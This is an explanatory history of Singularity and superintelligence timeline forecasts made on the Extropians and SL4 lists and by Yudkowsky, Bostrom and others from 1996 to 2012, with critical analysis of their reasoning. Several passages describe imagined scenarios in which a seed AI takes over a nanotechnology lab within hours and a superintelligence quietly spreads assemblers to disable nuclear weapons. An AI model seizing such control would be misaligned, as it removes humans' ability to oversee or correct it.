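# Timeline Forecasts in the Early AI Safety Community, from the Late 1990s to 2012

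## Who made these forecasts and what they were forecasting

Between the late 1990s and about 2012, a small group of people, most of whom knew one another from internet mailing lists, tried to predict when machines would become more intelligent than humans. They thought this would determine humanity's future, for better or worse, and some of them intended to build such machines themselves. The field of AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, grew in large part out of their discussions.

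Their forecasts differed widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and writer, at first expected the event early in the 21st century. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, estimated a date from the computing power of the brain. Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a probability distribution centred on the 2020s. Others came to believe that no date could be trusted.

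### From the Extropians to LessWrong

The earliest meeting place was the Extropians mailing list. Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to lengthen life and push human abilities far past their present limits. According to Bostrom (2005) in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Max More and Tom Morrow began publishing *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and then founded the Extropy Institute. Its conferences and email list brought together people who had been pursuing cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), space colonies and life extension in separate groups. A 1998 Extropy Institute notice, reposted as *Re: membership?*, dates the list to 1991. A reporter for The Observer (1995) visited a group of Extropians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California, among them programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. According to *The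 Subculture*, the community had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around the time the Institute began.

Bostrom joined the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s. He remembered Anders Sandberg, later a neuroscience student in Sweden, Hal Finney, a programmer, and Robin Hanson, an economist, as among its more thoughtful regulars. Yudkowsky was also a member while still in his teens. In a message of November 2000, *Re: Extropians Mailing List*, he called the list the "de facto major rendezvous point for futurists" and gave this as his first reason for still being there.

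In April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new list in *LIST: Singularitarians* for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, roughly the creation of intelligence greater than human. He thought the Extropians talked too little about what to do now, and that none of those talking had the resources to act. He approved each member and wanted people with time, brains, influence or money, though he said brains were in greater supply than money. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0* later defined a Singularitarian as someone who works to produce the Singularity, so merely expecting it was not enough.

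The charter is an odd founding document for AI safety. Its stated aim was to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible", and under the list's rules most discussion of ethics, and any debate over whether a given future was desirable in principle, had to go back to the Extropians. Many of the earliest dates come from people who were impatient for the Singularity, and fear of it came later. Worley's FAQ already combines the two attitudes. He thought the Singularity had a high chance of going wrong at that moment, but still wanted it about as soon as possible because he thought delay would mean more deaths.

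A third list, SL4, carried its first email in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale ranking ideas about the future by how much they would disturb a listener. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced subjects. According to SL4's chat page from about 2004, a dozen or more people were always in the room, and many of them also used the Extropy and immortality rooms on the same server.

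The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence soon grew out of the lists. Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records its first official purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for people. The Institute therefore planned to build the technology it was forecasting. By 2010 its purpose had widened to include improving humanity's odds of surviving future technology in general, and in January 2013 it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It also held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012.

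Bostrom worked through the universities instead. In February 1998 he announced the World Transhumanist Association, which he had founded with the British philosopher David Pearce. Its aim, he wrote in *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association* (1998), was to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". By 2005 it had about 3,000 members, most of whom had no particular interest in predicting when AI would arrive. That year he came closer to that aim with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur whose gift to the university included enough to pay a few people for three years. Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires.

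Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the Oxford institute at first had three salaried researchers besides its director and did much of its work on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European grant paid for it. AI became a main subject only around 2010, after one chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) grew longer than he intended. That chapter became his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

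The Oxford and Singularity Institute circles met on Overcoming Bias, a blog about rationality and the future that Hanson and the Oxford institute started in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote a large share of the early posts, and in February 2009 he used them to seed a new site, LessWrong, where much of the later argument about timelines took place. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had been on most of the earlier lists, described LessWrong in *everything-list and the Singularity* as sponsored by the Future of Humanity Institute and effectively "owned" by Yudkowsky.

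The same few people appear in all of these places. The group was roughly a couple of hundred people around the mailing lists and two institutes with a handful of staff each, and far fewer published a worked-out forecast. When two of them agreed on a date, their agreement was seldom independent evidence for it, because they had usually read the same essays and argued with the same people.

The forecasters were largely separate from academic AI. University researchers mostly built programs for particular tasks and published in journals and conferences, while the people on the mailing lists wrote emails and web pages about where AI would ultimately lead. Sandberg remembers that most mainstream thinkers saw AI as moving slowly, and that his institute was "somewhat unusual" in expecting it to become transformative in the not-too-distant future. However, *An interactive version of the extropians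 mailing list* (2026) names Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of academic AI, among the list's notable members, and the 2009 edition of the standard university AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI.

One drawback of working outside the universities was that forecasters didn't have to satisfy a referee who knew neuroscience or chip design before publishing a date. Bostrom, who was not a neutral judge, thought the quality of the transhumanist lists varied ("putting it mildly") but that the best exchanges were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

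### The events they dated

A date from this group means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to. The least ambitious forecasts were for hardware with as much raw computing power as a human brain, measured in operations per second (ops). Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s, and the group adopted his date. Such machines would still need the right software to be intelligent. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is software that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work a person can, though definitions varied by author. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's usage, means an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

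The Singularity is the hardest of these terms to define. The group took it from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he used it to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human and the runaway change that would follow. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People might also become superhuman through very close links with computers, or through biology. The Singularity could therefore happen without human-level AI in the ordinary sense, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier.

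Other people soon used "Singularity" to mean other things. In a letter to the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) complained that a columnist had defined it as the rushing pace of change. He gave examples of dates that people could confuse by calling each "the date of the Singularity". One was a well-known estimate of 2035, which came from matching the growth of computing power to a guess about the brain. Another came from a graph that showed world population going to infinity in 2029, which has nothing to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky insisted on Vinge's sense of the word, which this report also uses.

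Some forecasters expected a seed AI, a program that starts below human ability but repeatedly improves its own design until it surpasses its makers. They could put the decisive moment earlier than human-level AI, because the first version would not need to be able to do most of what a person can. The early Singularitarians were often forecasting when somebody might write a good enough first version, which makes their dates look less strange.

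### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Many of these writers switched from one forecast event to another as if a few years' difference hardly mattered. Their argument for this dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Vinge quoted the passage and extended it to human-equivalent machines, writing that if people could build those, they could soon afterwards build something more intelligent.

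Part of the step from human-level to superhuman AI needs no self-improvement, because a program that matches a person will soon think faster than one if computers keep getting faster. If their speed doubled every eighteen months, the same program would run about a hundred times faster after ten years. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought it a poor picture of superhuman intelligence. He doubted that a dog's mind, run for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

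The stronger argument is based on machines doing the research. Worley's FAQ gives the simplest version. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own and moves onto it. Because it then thinks twice as fast, it designs the next doubling in half the time. Yudkowsky put numbers to the same idea, half-seriously by his own account. If computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the work, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. Two years plus one year plus six months, and so on without end, adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time.

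That sum depends on every part of the work speeding up together. If each round also contains a step that takes three months however fast the AI thinks, such as building a factory or waiting for a physical experiment, there can be at most four doublings a year. That is still an alarming sixteenfold gain every year, but it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Worley included nanotechnology in his version of the loop, presumably because very fast manufacturing would remove this kind of delay.

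Vinge worried that people might never manage to automate design work. He guessed that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence. Bostrom noted in 2005 that some transhumanists thought the Singularity likely, while others thought it more likely that progress in AI would never bring any very sudden change. For the second group, human-level AI and superintelligence were separate events to forecast, possibly decades apart.

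### Point dates, ranges and probability distributions

The forecasts also differ in how much they commit their authors to. Someone who forecasts a single year, such as 2020, is not sure of that exact year, so readers have to guess whether it is the most likely year, the year by which the author sees a 50% chance of the event, or just a round number.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for the past thirty years. Unlike a forecast that is always thirty years away, Vinge's range can turn out to be wrong, though he did not say whether he put the chance of that at, for example, one in ten or one in a hundred. Worley's FAQ reported that Singularitarians' answers all fell between "now" and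 somewhere around 2030. That range shows how far several people disagreed and does not measure any one person's doubt. It was also conditional, because most of them held that if nothing had happened by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it.

A probability distribution covers all the years in which someone thinks an event could happen, including very late ones, and the chance that it never happens. A single year can hide much of this information. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving in the 2020s, 25% in the 2030s, 15% in the 2040s, and 30% at some later time, around 2100 on average. The most likely decade is the 2020s. The median, the year with even odds before and after, is about 2038, and the mean, or probability-weighted average, is about 2053. All three accurately summarize one person's opinion, but in a newspaper they would look like forecasts from three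 people who disagree. If the forecaster also allows some chance that human-level AI never arrives, the mean is no longer meaningful, but the median usually still is.

The Singularitarians were predicting something they intended to do themselves, so it is often hard to tell whether a year they gave was a forecast or a target date, meaning the year by which they wanted it done. The two are easy to tell apart when a philosopher is estimating the computing power of the brain.

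## Singularitarian dates for superintelligence, 1996 to 2002

Yudkowsky gave a date for the Singularity at least eight times between November 1996 and January 2002. His central date moved from about 2025 to about 2010, with some backtracking, and several of the dates were for things he hoped to do himself. Most of the posts are still online, so readers can check his reasons for each date and each change.

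### One essay, three dates

The first date comes from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay that Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced to the Extropians list when he was seventeen. He wanted to show how incomprehensible a mind smarter than a human would be, and he advised getting to the Singularity as fast as possible. The date was secondary, and it varies with the version. The version that Hanson (1998) quoted in *Singularity* had computers reaching human-equivalent power around 2035 at the old rate of progress. The opening that Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied onto her blog gave the year as 2021.

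Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996) gave yet another year, 2025, in *Nanotechnology*, where he summed up the argument in six lines for a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. He put the brain's requirement at 10^17 ops and the speed of current computers at 10^12, a 100,000-fold gap. Closing it would take nearly seventeen doublings, or about 25 years at one doubling every eighteen months, and so last until late 2021. AIs would then take over the research, and their ever-shorter doublings would add three more years. The 2021 in the later essay is probably the date this calculation reaches before those three years are added.

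The result is sensitive to its inputs. A doubling time of two years instead of eighteen months gives about 2034, and a brain estimate ten times higher adds five years. Yudkowsky did not put much weight on the result. He told the same stranger that the arguments were "actually totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic because exponential growth runs out (bacteria in a dish never outweigh the world), and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

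In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on the passage, calling it the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it only to illustrate feedback, since nothing justified an endless run of eighteen-month doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. Hanson answered that it was still by far the most technical argument about timing he could find on Yudkowsky's pages. In another message that day, he asked why he could find no published, editor-reviewed analysis if so many people agreed. Yudkowsky declined to supply equations because he thought they would make his rough models look more exact than they were.

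He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain's and the help of a "Manhattan Project", he could have an AI of superhuman scientific ability running within five years, or within ten with much less computing power. He believed the Singularity would happen because "I, personally, think I can do it." From then on, his dates depended less on Moore's law and more on his opinion of his own prospects as an AI designer, which nobody else could check.

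### Back and forth between 2025 and 2008

In October 1997, Yudkowsky had already named 2008 as the most probable year, using a method he called his "oddest calculating method yet". He reckoned that the expected date had been 2035 in 1980 and 2020 in 1995, so it was moving one year earlier each year. If that continued, the expected date would match the current date in 2008. Hal Finney doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035. Yudkowsky, working from memory, credited the figure to Moravec and dated it to 1980 or possibly 1984. Even if he remembered correctly, the method extrapolates from only two points, and how quickly forecasters revise their dates is poor evidence of when anyone will build superintelligence.

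In January 1999, Yudkowsky returned to 2025 as his date. In *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky 1999), he expected a major upheaval within fifteen years, starting with software that pools people's recommendations and with "neurohacking", the deliberate alteration of the brain to improve it. Nanotechnology might become a factor at any time. He wrote that it "should all be over" by 2025, with 2005 as the minimum and 2040 as the maximum. "Over" included human extinction, which he thought self-copying nanomachines were most likely to cause. The range is therefore a forecast of a Singularity or human extinction, whichever came first, and not of superintelligence alone.

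Nine months later, Yudkowsky (1999) gave the most precise date of all in *>H*, which set out a "hoped-for timeline" in which nothing much happens until 2007. That July the Singularity Institute books a day on which people everywhere will donate their computers' idle time to charity, and on that day, 8 January 2008, it uses the computers to run a seed AI. At 9 a.m. Eastern time the AI gets past its last bottleneck and starts rewriting itself. By ten it has taken over a small nanotechnology lab in the Institute's basement, by eleven its machines are copying themselves throughout the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity occurs. The Institute did not exist when Yudkowsky wrote this, and he co-founded it nine months later. The hours are not a forecast, but they show how fast he thought the last stage could go.

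By January 2001 the hope had become an expectation. In *What's in store for 2008?*, Fehlinger (2001), a list member, quoted Yudkowsky's remark that his date had "moved from 2025 to 2008" and asked what had changed. Fehlinger remembered an earlier date of 2035, when he would have been 83, and was delighted that the Singularity might now come before he had paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky warned him to keep up the payments, because the range still went up to 2020, but said that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

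That October Yudkowsky gave a 90% probability to a Singularity between 2005 and 2020, extending the range to 2025 if nobody organized a drive for it. In January 2002 he gave 2005 to 2020 again, with 2008 to 2015 as the likelier part. He later explained that the narrower range had been his real guess, and that he had widened it until a Singularity outside the range seemed unlikely. Both the 2020 and 2025 end dates have now passed without a Singularity, an outcome to which he gave at most a 10% chance. A careful forecaster can be unlucky, but the reasons he gave for the early dates make bad luck a doubtful explanation.

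### Why he moved the date to 2008

Yudkowsky gave Fehlinger four reasons, the first about his own work. He used to picture the Singularity as a far-off day when the whole human race would link its computers to run a seed AI. Now he thought he had worked out how to build one himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers wired together. If he was right, nobody needed to wait for better hardware or a worldwide effort.

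The cluster was only for development, however, so Yudkowsky could use its price to estimate when he might start, which was immediately, but not when he would finish. In August 2001 a list member took one of his examples, 32 processors running at 2 GHz, as the minimum for a seed AI and calculated that about $10,000 would soon buy twice that. Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the number "out of thin air" and that it was nowhere near human equivalence. If human equivalence were that cheap, he added, "we probably really would have AI by now".

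His confidence in the design was also very recent. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) had argued that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding and would take an entire open-source industry. After the Institute was founded, he added a note reversing this, because he now understood seed AI better and thought a private team might manage it. He had changed his mind within about a year, based on a design that he had not yet turned into a working AI.

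Yudkowsky gave a number for only one of his reasons, which concerned the brain. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while a desktop processor of 2001 ran at around a billion cycles a second. He argued that the brain uses most of its parallel power to do in one slow step what a fast chip would do in a quick series of steps. He compared this to running a spreadsheet on a 200 Hz processor, which would need a massive amount of parallel hardware. Someone who counted all that hardware would greatly overestimate the computing power a spreadsheet requires. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude", or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

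This reason is almost enough by itself to explain the new date. A thousandfold cut removes ten doublings, or fifteen years at eighteen months each, and a ten-thousandfold cut removes about twenty years. Taking fifteen to twenty years off 2025 gives 2005 to 2010, with 2008 near the middle.

The argument is sound for some tasks. To add two long numbers, a fast chip can carry from digit to digit with very few parts. A slow machine that must answer in one or two steps has to work out many possible carries at once and discard most of them, so it does more work. Other tasks are parallel by nature, such as applying the same filter to every patch of an image, and take as many operations on a fast chip as on a slow one. These tasks limit the total saving. If they make up 1% of the brain's operations, the saving can't exceed a factor of 100. For a factor of 1,000 they can make up at most 0.1%, and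 for a factor of 10,000 at most 0.01%. Seeing and hearing seem to involve a good deal of such work, and Yudkowsky's message included no breakdown of the brain's operations that would settle the matter.

If he was still starting from his 1996 figure, the cut lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^13 to 10^14 ops. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. If speeds doubled every eighteen months, the fastest machines would pass the reduced estimate between about 2002 and 2007, and they did so slightly earlier. By 2008 the fastest machine ran at about 10^15 ops, and human-level AI had not arrived. Either he had cut the estimate too far or hardware had never been the main obstacle. In the second case, a better estimate of the brain's power gave him no reason to bring the date forward.

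Yudkowsky also wrote that nanotechnology had moved "waay faster than I expected", as had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of Singularitarian ideas, though to a lesser extent. He gave Fehlinger no examples. In a letter of March 2000, Yudkowsky had mocked a forecast that materials science would reach the level of single atoms in 2040, asking "Have you read the news lately?" Finney was more skeptical. In November 1996 he pointed out that an assembler, a machine that puts things together atom by atom, is very hard to build without already having one. An assembler would contain millions of atoms, and he saw little progress since researchers had spelled out "IBM" with a few of them. Finney was right about the pace, as nobody had built an assembler by 2008. Even rapid progress would have been ambiguous evidence about when AI would arrive. Nanotechnology promised faster computers,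 but it also posed a danger that AI had to arrive in time to prevent, as the next section explains. That danger affects when people need AI, which may be well before anyone can build it.

The last reason was that Yudkowsky had started asking a different question. He used to wonder how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. He would not reach retirement age until the 2040s, so any date before then gave the same answer to the pension question, and guessing too late did no harm. Deciding when to act called for an early date, because someone who planned for 2020 would miss the chance if the Singularity came in 2008. A person could switch from 2025 to 2008 for this reason without changing any beliefs about AI. But Yudkowsky's beliefs had changed too. In January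 1999, 2025 had been his middle figure between 2005 and 2040, and two years later he dismissed it as far too late.

### Target dates and projections

Yudkowsky had already distinguished the date he wanted from the date he expected. He made *The Plan to Singularity* public on 1 January 2000, and Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced that "the target date is 2010" if work started soon. In the plan he called this an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course. He preferred 2005 to 2010, and he stressed that 2010 was "not the most likely date". He estimated that 2010 was the deadline for beating more destructive technologies, and he warned that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on delaying until 2020. The label "CRNS time", for "Current Rate No Singularity", referred to a projection of when a technology would arrive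 if work continued at its present rate and no Singularity came first.

If research goes badly, a projection should move later. A target that depends on an outside danger should stay where it is, and the people aiming for it should work harder or look for more money. Yudkowsky also tied his target to funding. He wrote that he would like the Singularity to occur in 2005, and that he would have a reasonable chance of bringing it about if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The later opening of "Staring into the Singularity" includes both kinds of date. He wrote that the numbers match in 2021, then added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

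He did not always keep his goals and forecasts apart. He gave 2008 as a probable year in 1997, as a hope in 1999 and as his expectation in 2001, and the Institute also hoped to finish at about that time. Someone who plans to build what he is forecasting is likely to mix the two, because the more confident he becomes of meeting his target date, the more that date looks like the most likely one. Other people also lost track. The message he was answering in January 2002 came from a list member who thought he had predicted a sudden take-off in 2006, which he could not recall doing. He missed his goal of 2010, and his forecast of 2005 to 2020 failed.

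### Clemmensen and the Singularitarian FAQ

Dan Clemmensen expected the Singularity even sooner than Yudkowsky did, and for a different reason. He set out his view in an April 1996 paper, which Broderick (2002) reposted in *Paths to the Singularity*. Clemmensen thought the first superhuman intelligence would be a partnership between one or more people and the computers of the internet. People would supply the goals, pattern recognition and decisions, and the computers would supply storage, calculation and display, through equipment as simple as a joystick, a microphone and a video game screen. He wrote that existing hardware would probably be enough and that only the software was missing. He gave no year, but he expected the partnership, once it existed, to absorb the internet's computers within hours and gain control of manufacturing within three weeks at most.

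This route was attractive because it required no breakthrough in understanding the mind, so its timetable did not depend on closing the gaps in AI research that worried other forecasters. But the person directing the computers would not get any faster, and if each round of improvement waits for human decisions, no round can take less time than those decisions do. The runaway growth that Clemmensen described would require computers to make the decisions too, which brings back the problem of understanding the mind that he had hoped to avoid.

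The Singularitarians' predictions ranged from "now" to about 2030, and Worley explained the early end in his FAQ. Those who answered "now" believed the hardware already existed and only the software was lacking. Even they did not yet expect a "hard take-off", a leap to superintelligence too fast for anyone to react to, because nanotechnology was not ready. The earliest predictions for one were 2005 to 2010. Worley thought software mattered more than hardware.

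He also gave 2040 as a fallback date, writing that by then at the latest it should be possible to "brute force" the Singularity by using something like a genetic algorithm to try all code until a Friendly AI turned up. Trying all code is infeasible, since there are about 10^301 programs only 1,000 bits long. A genetic algorithm narrows the search by breeding from the programs that do best, but Yudkowsky's own example of evolving a mind by brute force used a computer the size of the Moon. The search would also have to run each candidate to test whether it was Friendly, and would presumably come across many dangerous ones first.

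### Objections on the list

Fehlinger did not believe the 2008 date either, though he wanted to. He expected 10 GHz desktop computers by then, but thought that even all the computers on the planet joined together would be too crude to compare with living tissue. His motto was "Cherchez la hardware", and he hoped for a breakthrough such as molecular or quantum computing. In his reply, Yudkowsky was in effect betting on software, and he gave a much lower estimate of the hardware it would need.

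The day after Yudkowsky gave his reasons, Samantha Atkins (not one of the two Atkinses who had co-founded the Institute) asked "Where is the beef?" She wanted to see the project, funding and staffing plans. She also asked for a write-up of the claim about slow neurons, with evidence and, she hoped, some peer review. She wanted to know what anyone was doing beyond writing papers, and how people with talent or money could join in. She didn't need a theory of her own to object, because the claim that one person could build a superintelligence on a small cluster was only as credible as the design she was asking to see.

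Others thought it was a mistake to forecast dates at all. Finney argued in 1997 that AI had been 20 to 30 years away since the 1950s, and that people predicted wonders for that period because nobody can see that far ahead. Yudkowsky answered that the old forecasts were "wild optimism" rather than extrapolations from past progress, and asked how safe a date like 2008 was. This was a fair reply to the charge of playing safe, but by 2001 his own case for 2008 depended mostly on a design and a new theory of the brain, neither of which was an extrapolation. Finney also expected chip-makers to reach a limit within ten years, partly because they could not keep lowering the voltage. The voltage problem is a large part of why processor speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, though total computing power kept growing because manufacturers ran more processors in parallel.

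Andrew Lias went further in October 2000. He wrote that the Singularity might happen by 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow, and that it was "rather foolish" to assert that it would come before a given time. AI researchers had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with confident dates, he argued, and many outsiders therefore considered the field a joke. He also distrusted confident pessimism, since science-fiction writers had expected Moon colonies by 2000 and none had foreseen small computers. Eugene Leitl, another regular, called this "too harsh" and replied that people could surely assign probabilities, provided that no war or other catastrophe intervened. He thought the Singularity was extremely unlikely to happen tomorrow and most likely to happen slightly after 2020, and he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2050. Leitl was right that ignorance does not make every year equally likely, but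 he gave no reason for his choice of the most likely date.

A year later a list member wondered whether young people expected the Singularity sooner than older people did. Clemmensen, who was in his fifties, was a counterexample. Leitl joked that forecasters who chose 2040 or 2050 could escape embarrassment by moving into a home for the elderly, or into a dewar, the flask in which cryonics companies store frozen bodies. Yudkowsky took this seriously, and thought that fear of looking foolish led people to plan for 2040 when nearly all the probability lay before 2020. He wrote that a Singularity in 2050 was "absurd" and not worth planning for unless there was a nuclear war or a violent revolt against technology, though he accepted that he might be wrong.

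## Nanotechnology as the deadline for building AI

Yudkowsky's 2010 target was a response to the danger of molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build things atom by atom with tiny self-copying machines. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. According to a profile in MIT Technology Review, he thought it could cure illness, end poverty and clear up pollution, but warned that nanoweapons could cause mass destruction. Many transhumanists believed both claims. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lived with the prospect since he was eleven.

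They had several reasons to expect nanotechnology before AI. Drexler had followed his first book with a much more technical one, *Nanosystems* (1992), and nobody had comparable plans for a mind. Living cells already build things molecule by molecule, so the goal was physically possible. Laboratories were also reporting progress. Yudkowsky listed the scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip can detect and move single atoms, the letters "IBM" spelled in xenon atoms, which had not impressed Finney, and chemical bonds made by mechanical manipulation. A company called Zyvex had set out to build an assembler.

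This evidence was weaker than it looked. Cells show that molecular machines are possible, just as brains show that intelligence is possible, but neither fact shows when people could build them. Drexler's designs also described the finished machines better than they described how to build them. Most physical scientists told MIT Technology Review that matter at the nanoscale followed its own mysterious rules, while Drexler described in precise detail how the factories would work.

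### Grey goo and the "quick kill"

In the January 1999 message that gave 2025 as the date by which everything should be over, Yudkowsky also predicted the order in which new technologies would arrive. He expected that recommendation software would put heavy stress on society, and that at about the same time neurohacking would provoke religious riots and most governments would ban it. He gave nanotechnology no fixed place in the sequence, calling it a "wild card", and thought its first uses would be "entirely destructive".

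The disaster he thought most likely was grey goo, a mass of self-copying machines that consumes the living world as raw material. If a machine the weight of a bacterium copied itself every hour, and each copy did the same, it and its descendants would weigh about as much as all life on Earth after a hundred doublings, or a little over four days. Real machines would lack the energy and materials to keep up that pace, but even a much slower spread would be a catastrophe.

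Yudkowsky expected researchers at Zyvex or the Foresight Institute, the nonprofit that Drexler chaired, to publish their results naively. He also doubted that any project could hire enough people to be useful without hiring someone who wanted to take over the world. He suggested that researchers work in groups of three, submit to the best available truth tests, and ideally keep the equipment on the Moon, next to a nuclear weapon.

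Nanotechnology would also provide the computers to run a seed AI, but Yudkowsky thought the Singularitarians would not have time to use them. He expected any seed AI that already existed to be too crude to take advantage of the new hardware, and programs designed for it to need months of debugging, during which somebody would release the grey goo. He concluded that AI had to come first, which he called a "quick kill", and thought the best way to achieve this was an open-source project on the scale of Linux.

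By the time of his plan a year later, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about which disaster was most likely. He still thought grey goo was possible, but he called nanowar, the large-scale military use of nanotechnology, "far more likely, and far more deadly".

### Why nuclear deterrence would not carry over

Nuclear weapons discouraged war between the superpowers because each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland thought nanotechnology would end this balance. His paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* explained that self-copying factories let a country multiply its arsenal quickly and at low cost. If arsenals doubled every week, a country that started a month late would face sixteen times as many weapons as it had, so every country would feel pressure to start early. New weapons might also disable nuclear missiles, and leaders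 with secret, untested arsenals could not be sure of their ability to retaliate. Once large forces were in close contact at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage.

Yudkowsky called this the "only halfway sane analysis" he had seen. In his summary, nanotechnology was far more destructive than nuclear weapons, easier to develop unnoticed, better suited to a first strike and more rewarding to use. "MAD won't work," he wrote of mutual assured destruction. He thought threatened nuclear powers might attack before a rival's nanotechnology was ready. He also considered "active shields" (defensive nanomachines) unrealistic, because he believed they might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to military ones. When another list member, Billy Brown, said that a nuclear war would set industry back only a couple of decades, Yudkowsky doubted that humanity's chances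 would be better the second time. He guessed that the means to build nanotechnology would recover faster than the internet.

Gubrud was more cautious about timing, writing that nobody was even close to an assembler and that it would be foolish to expect a small team to build one soon. He thought it might take a few decades and budgets of several billion dollars. He also argued that military production fully automated by AI would be just as destabilizing as self-copying factories. By his reasoning, developing AI before nanotechnology would not prevent the arms race unless the AI was powerful enough to end the rivalry between countries.

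Yudkowsky was counting on an AI powerful enough to control nanotechnology. In a passage from his plan that a reader quoted back to him in January 2000, he described assemblers spreading quietly through the world under the guidance of the new superintelligence. After perhaps a few hours, there would be enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. Nanotechnology would still arrive, but a single AI would control it, so humanity's safety would depend on that AI's goals.

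He admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or how long each would take. The timing matters because slow stages would give governments time to negotiate, which his deadline assumed they would not have.

### From CRNS time to a 2010 target

To work out how long he had, Yudkowsky compared when several technologies would arrive at the current rate of progress (their CRNS times), ignoring any help that one might give another. For nanotechnology, he cited a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting its arrival in 2015. After allowing for other experts' guesses and for progress since then, Yudkowsky gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. He added that the even-odds date might be 2010 or earlier, because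 of reported breakthroughs and "announced massive investments".

Yudkowsky forecast AI for 2020 and uploading (scanning a particular brain and running a functional copy of it on a computer) for 2040. He acknowledged that he was not explaining where the numbers came from. In September 1999 he had described 2020 as the time AI researchers would need to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". The gap between 2020 and his target therefore partly reflected how much he thought he could contribute.

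At these rates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. Yudkowsky did not expect to stop nanotechnology, since one of his planning rules was to assume that in any large group at least one person will do the thing you are worried about. AI therefore had to arrive by 2010, at least ten years earlier than projected.

His probabilities also help explain why he preferred 2005. If the chance outside each of his ranges is split evenly between earlier and later dates, nanotechnology has a 17.5% chance of arriving by 2007 and a 50% chance by 2012. Moving the whole curve two years earlier, to match his revised midpoint, gives a 17.5% chance that nanotechnology would arrive before an AI finished in 2005 and a 50% chance that it would arrive before one finished in 2010. An AI finished in 2020 would almost certainly be too late.

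The table applies the same reasoning to other routes to greater-than-human intelligence. It shows how many times faster each route would have had to progress than its current rate, starting from 2000.

| Route | Yudkowsky's CRNS date | Speed-up to finish by 2010 | Speed-up to finish by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2020 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Headbands linking minds to computers | 2020 | 2 times | 4 times |
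| People whose brains were altered in childhood | 2030 | 3 times | 6 times |
| Uploading | 2040 | 4 times | 8 times |

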